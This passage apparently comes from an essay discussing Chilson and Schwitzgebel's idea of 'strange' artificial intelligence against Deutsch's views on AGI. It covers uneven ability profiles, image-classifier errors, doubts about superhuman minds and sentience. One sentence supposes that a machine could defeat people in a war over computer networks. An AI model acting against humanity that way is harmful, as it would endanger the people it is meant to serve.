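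Suppose a person scores 60 on mathematics and 90 on recognizing objects, while a machine scores 95 and 50. If the two tasks count equally, the person wins by 75 to 72.5. If mathematics counts for 60 per cent, the machine wins by 77 to 72. The ranking changed only because the weights did, and no fact about intelligence determines which weights to use.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect artificial intelligence to be "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make. One of their examples is image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture because of changes too small for people to see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't notice, although some critics have concluded from these errors that the programs don't understand anything.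 People have blind spots too, and nobody takes an optical illusion as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

A difference in speed and memory alone doesn't easily explain an uneven profile like this. If two minds ran the same program, the one with more speed and memory should do at least as well at everything. A machine that beats people at some tasks and loses to them at others must be running a different program.

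Deutsch can agree, since he doesn't think any present system is an AGI. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the unevenness to last as long as machines are built differently from brains, even in systems with very broad abilities. An AGI, as defined here, could do every kind of human thinking, but it might find some kinds laborious, just as people have to calculate the number of edges of a tesseract because they can't picture one. It might be a million times faster than us at algebra and ten times slower at reading a face. The same-range claim could still be true, but the difference in speed would vary from task to task, so augmentation couldn't remove it just by speeding up human thought by a single factor.

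Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view also gives a reason to doubt that there could be a superhuman mind, because they deny that minds can be ranked in levels at all. Deutsch's reason is instead that people have already reached the highest level. Neither view implies that people are safe from machines, since a machine that is bad at folding laundry could still defeat us in a war fought over computer networks.

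The paper also raises a problem for Deutsch's guess that feeling comes with general intelligence. Intelligence may go together with sentience in the animals we know, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that the correlation might not hold in strange intelligences. Deutsch's evidence comes entirely from humans and their extinct relatives, who all had similar brains. An AGI built very differently might not be sentient.
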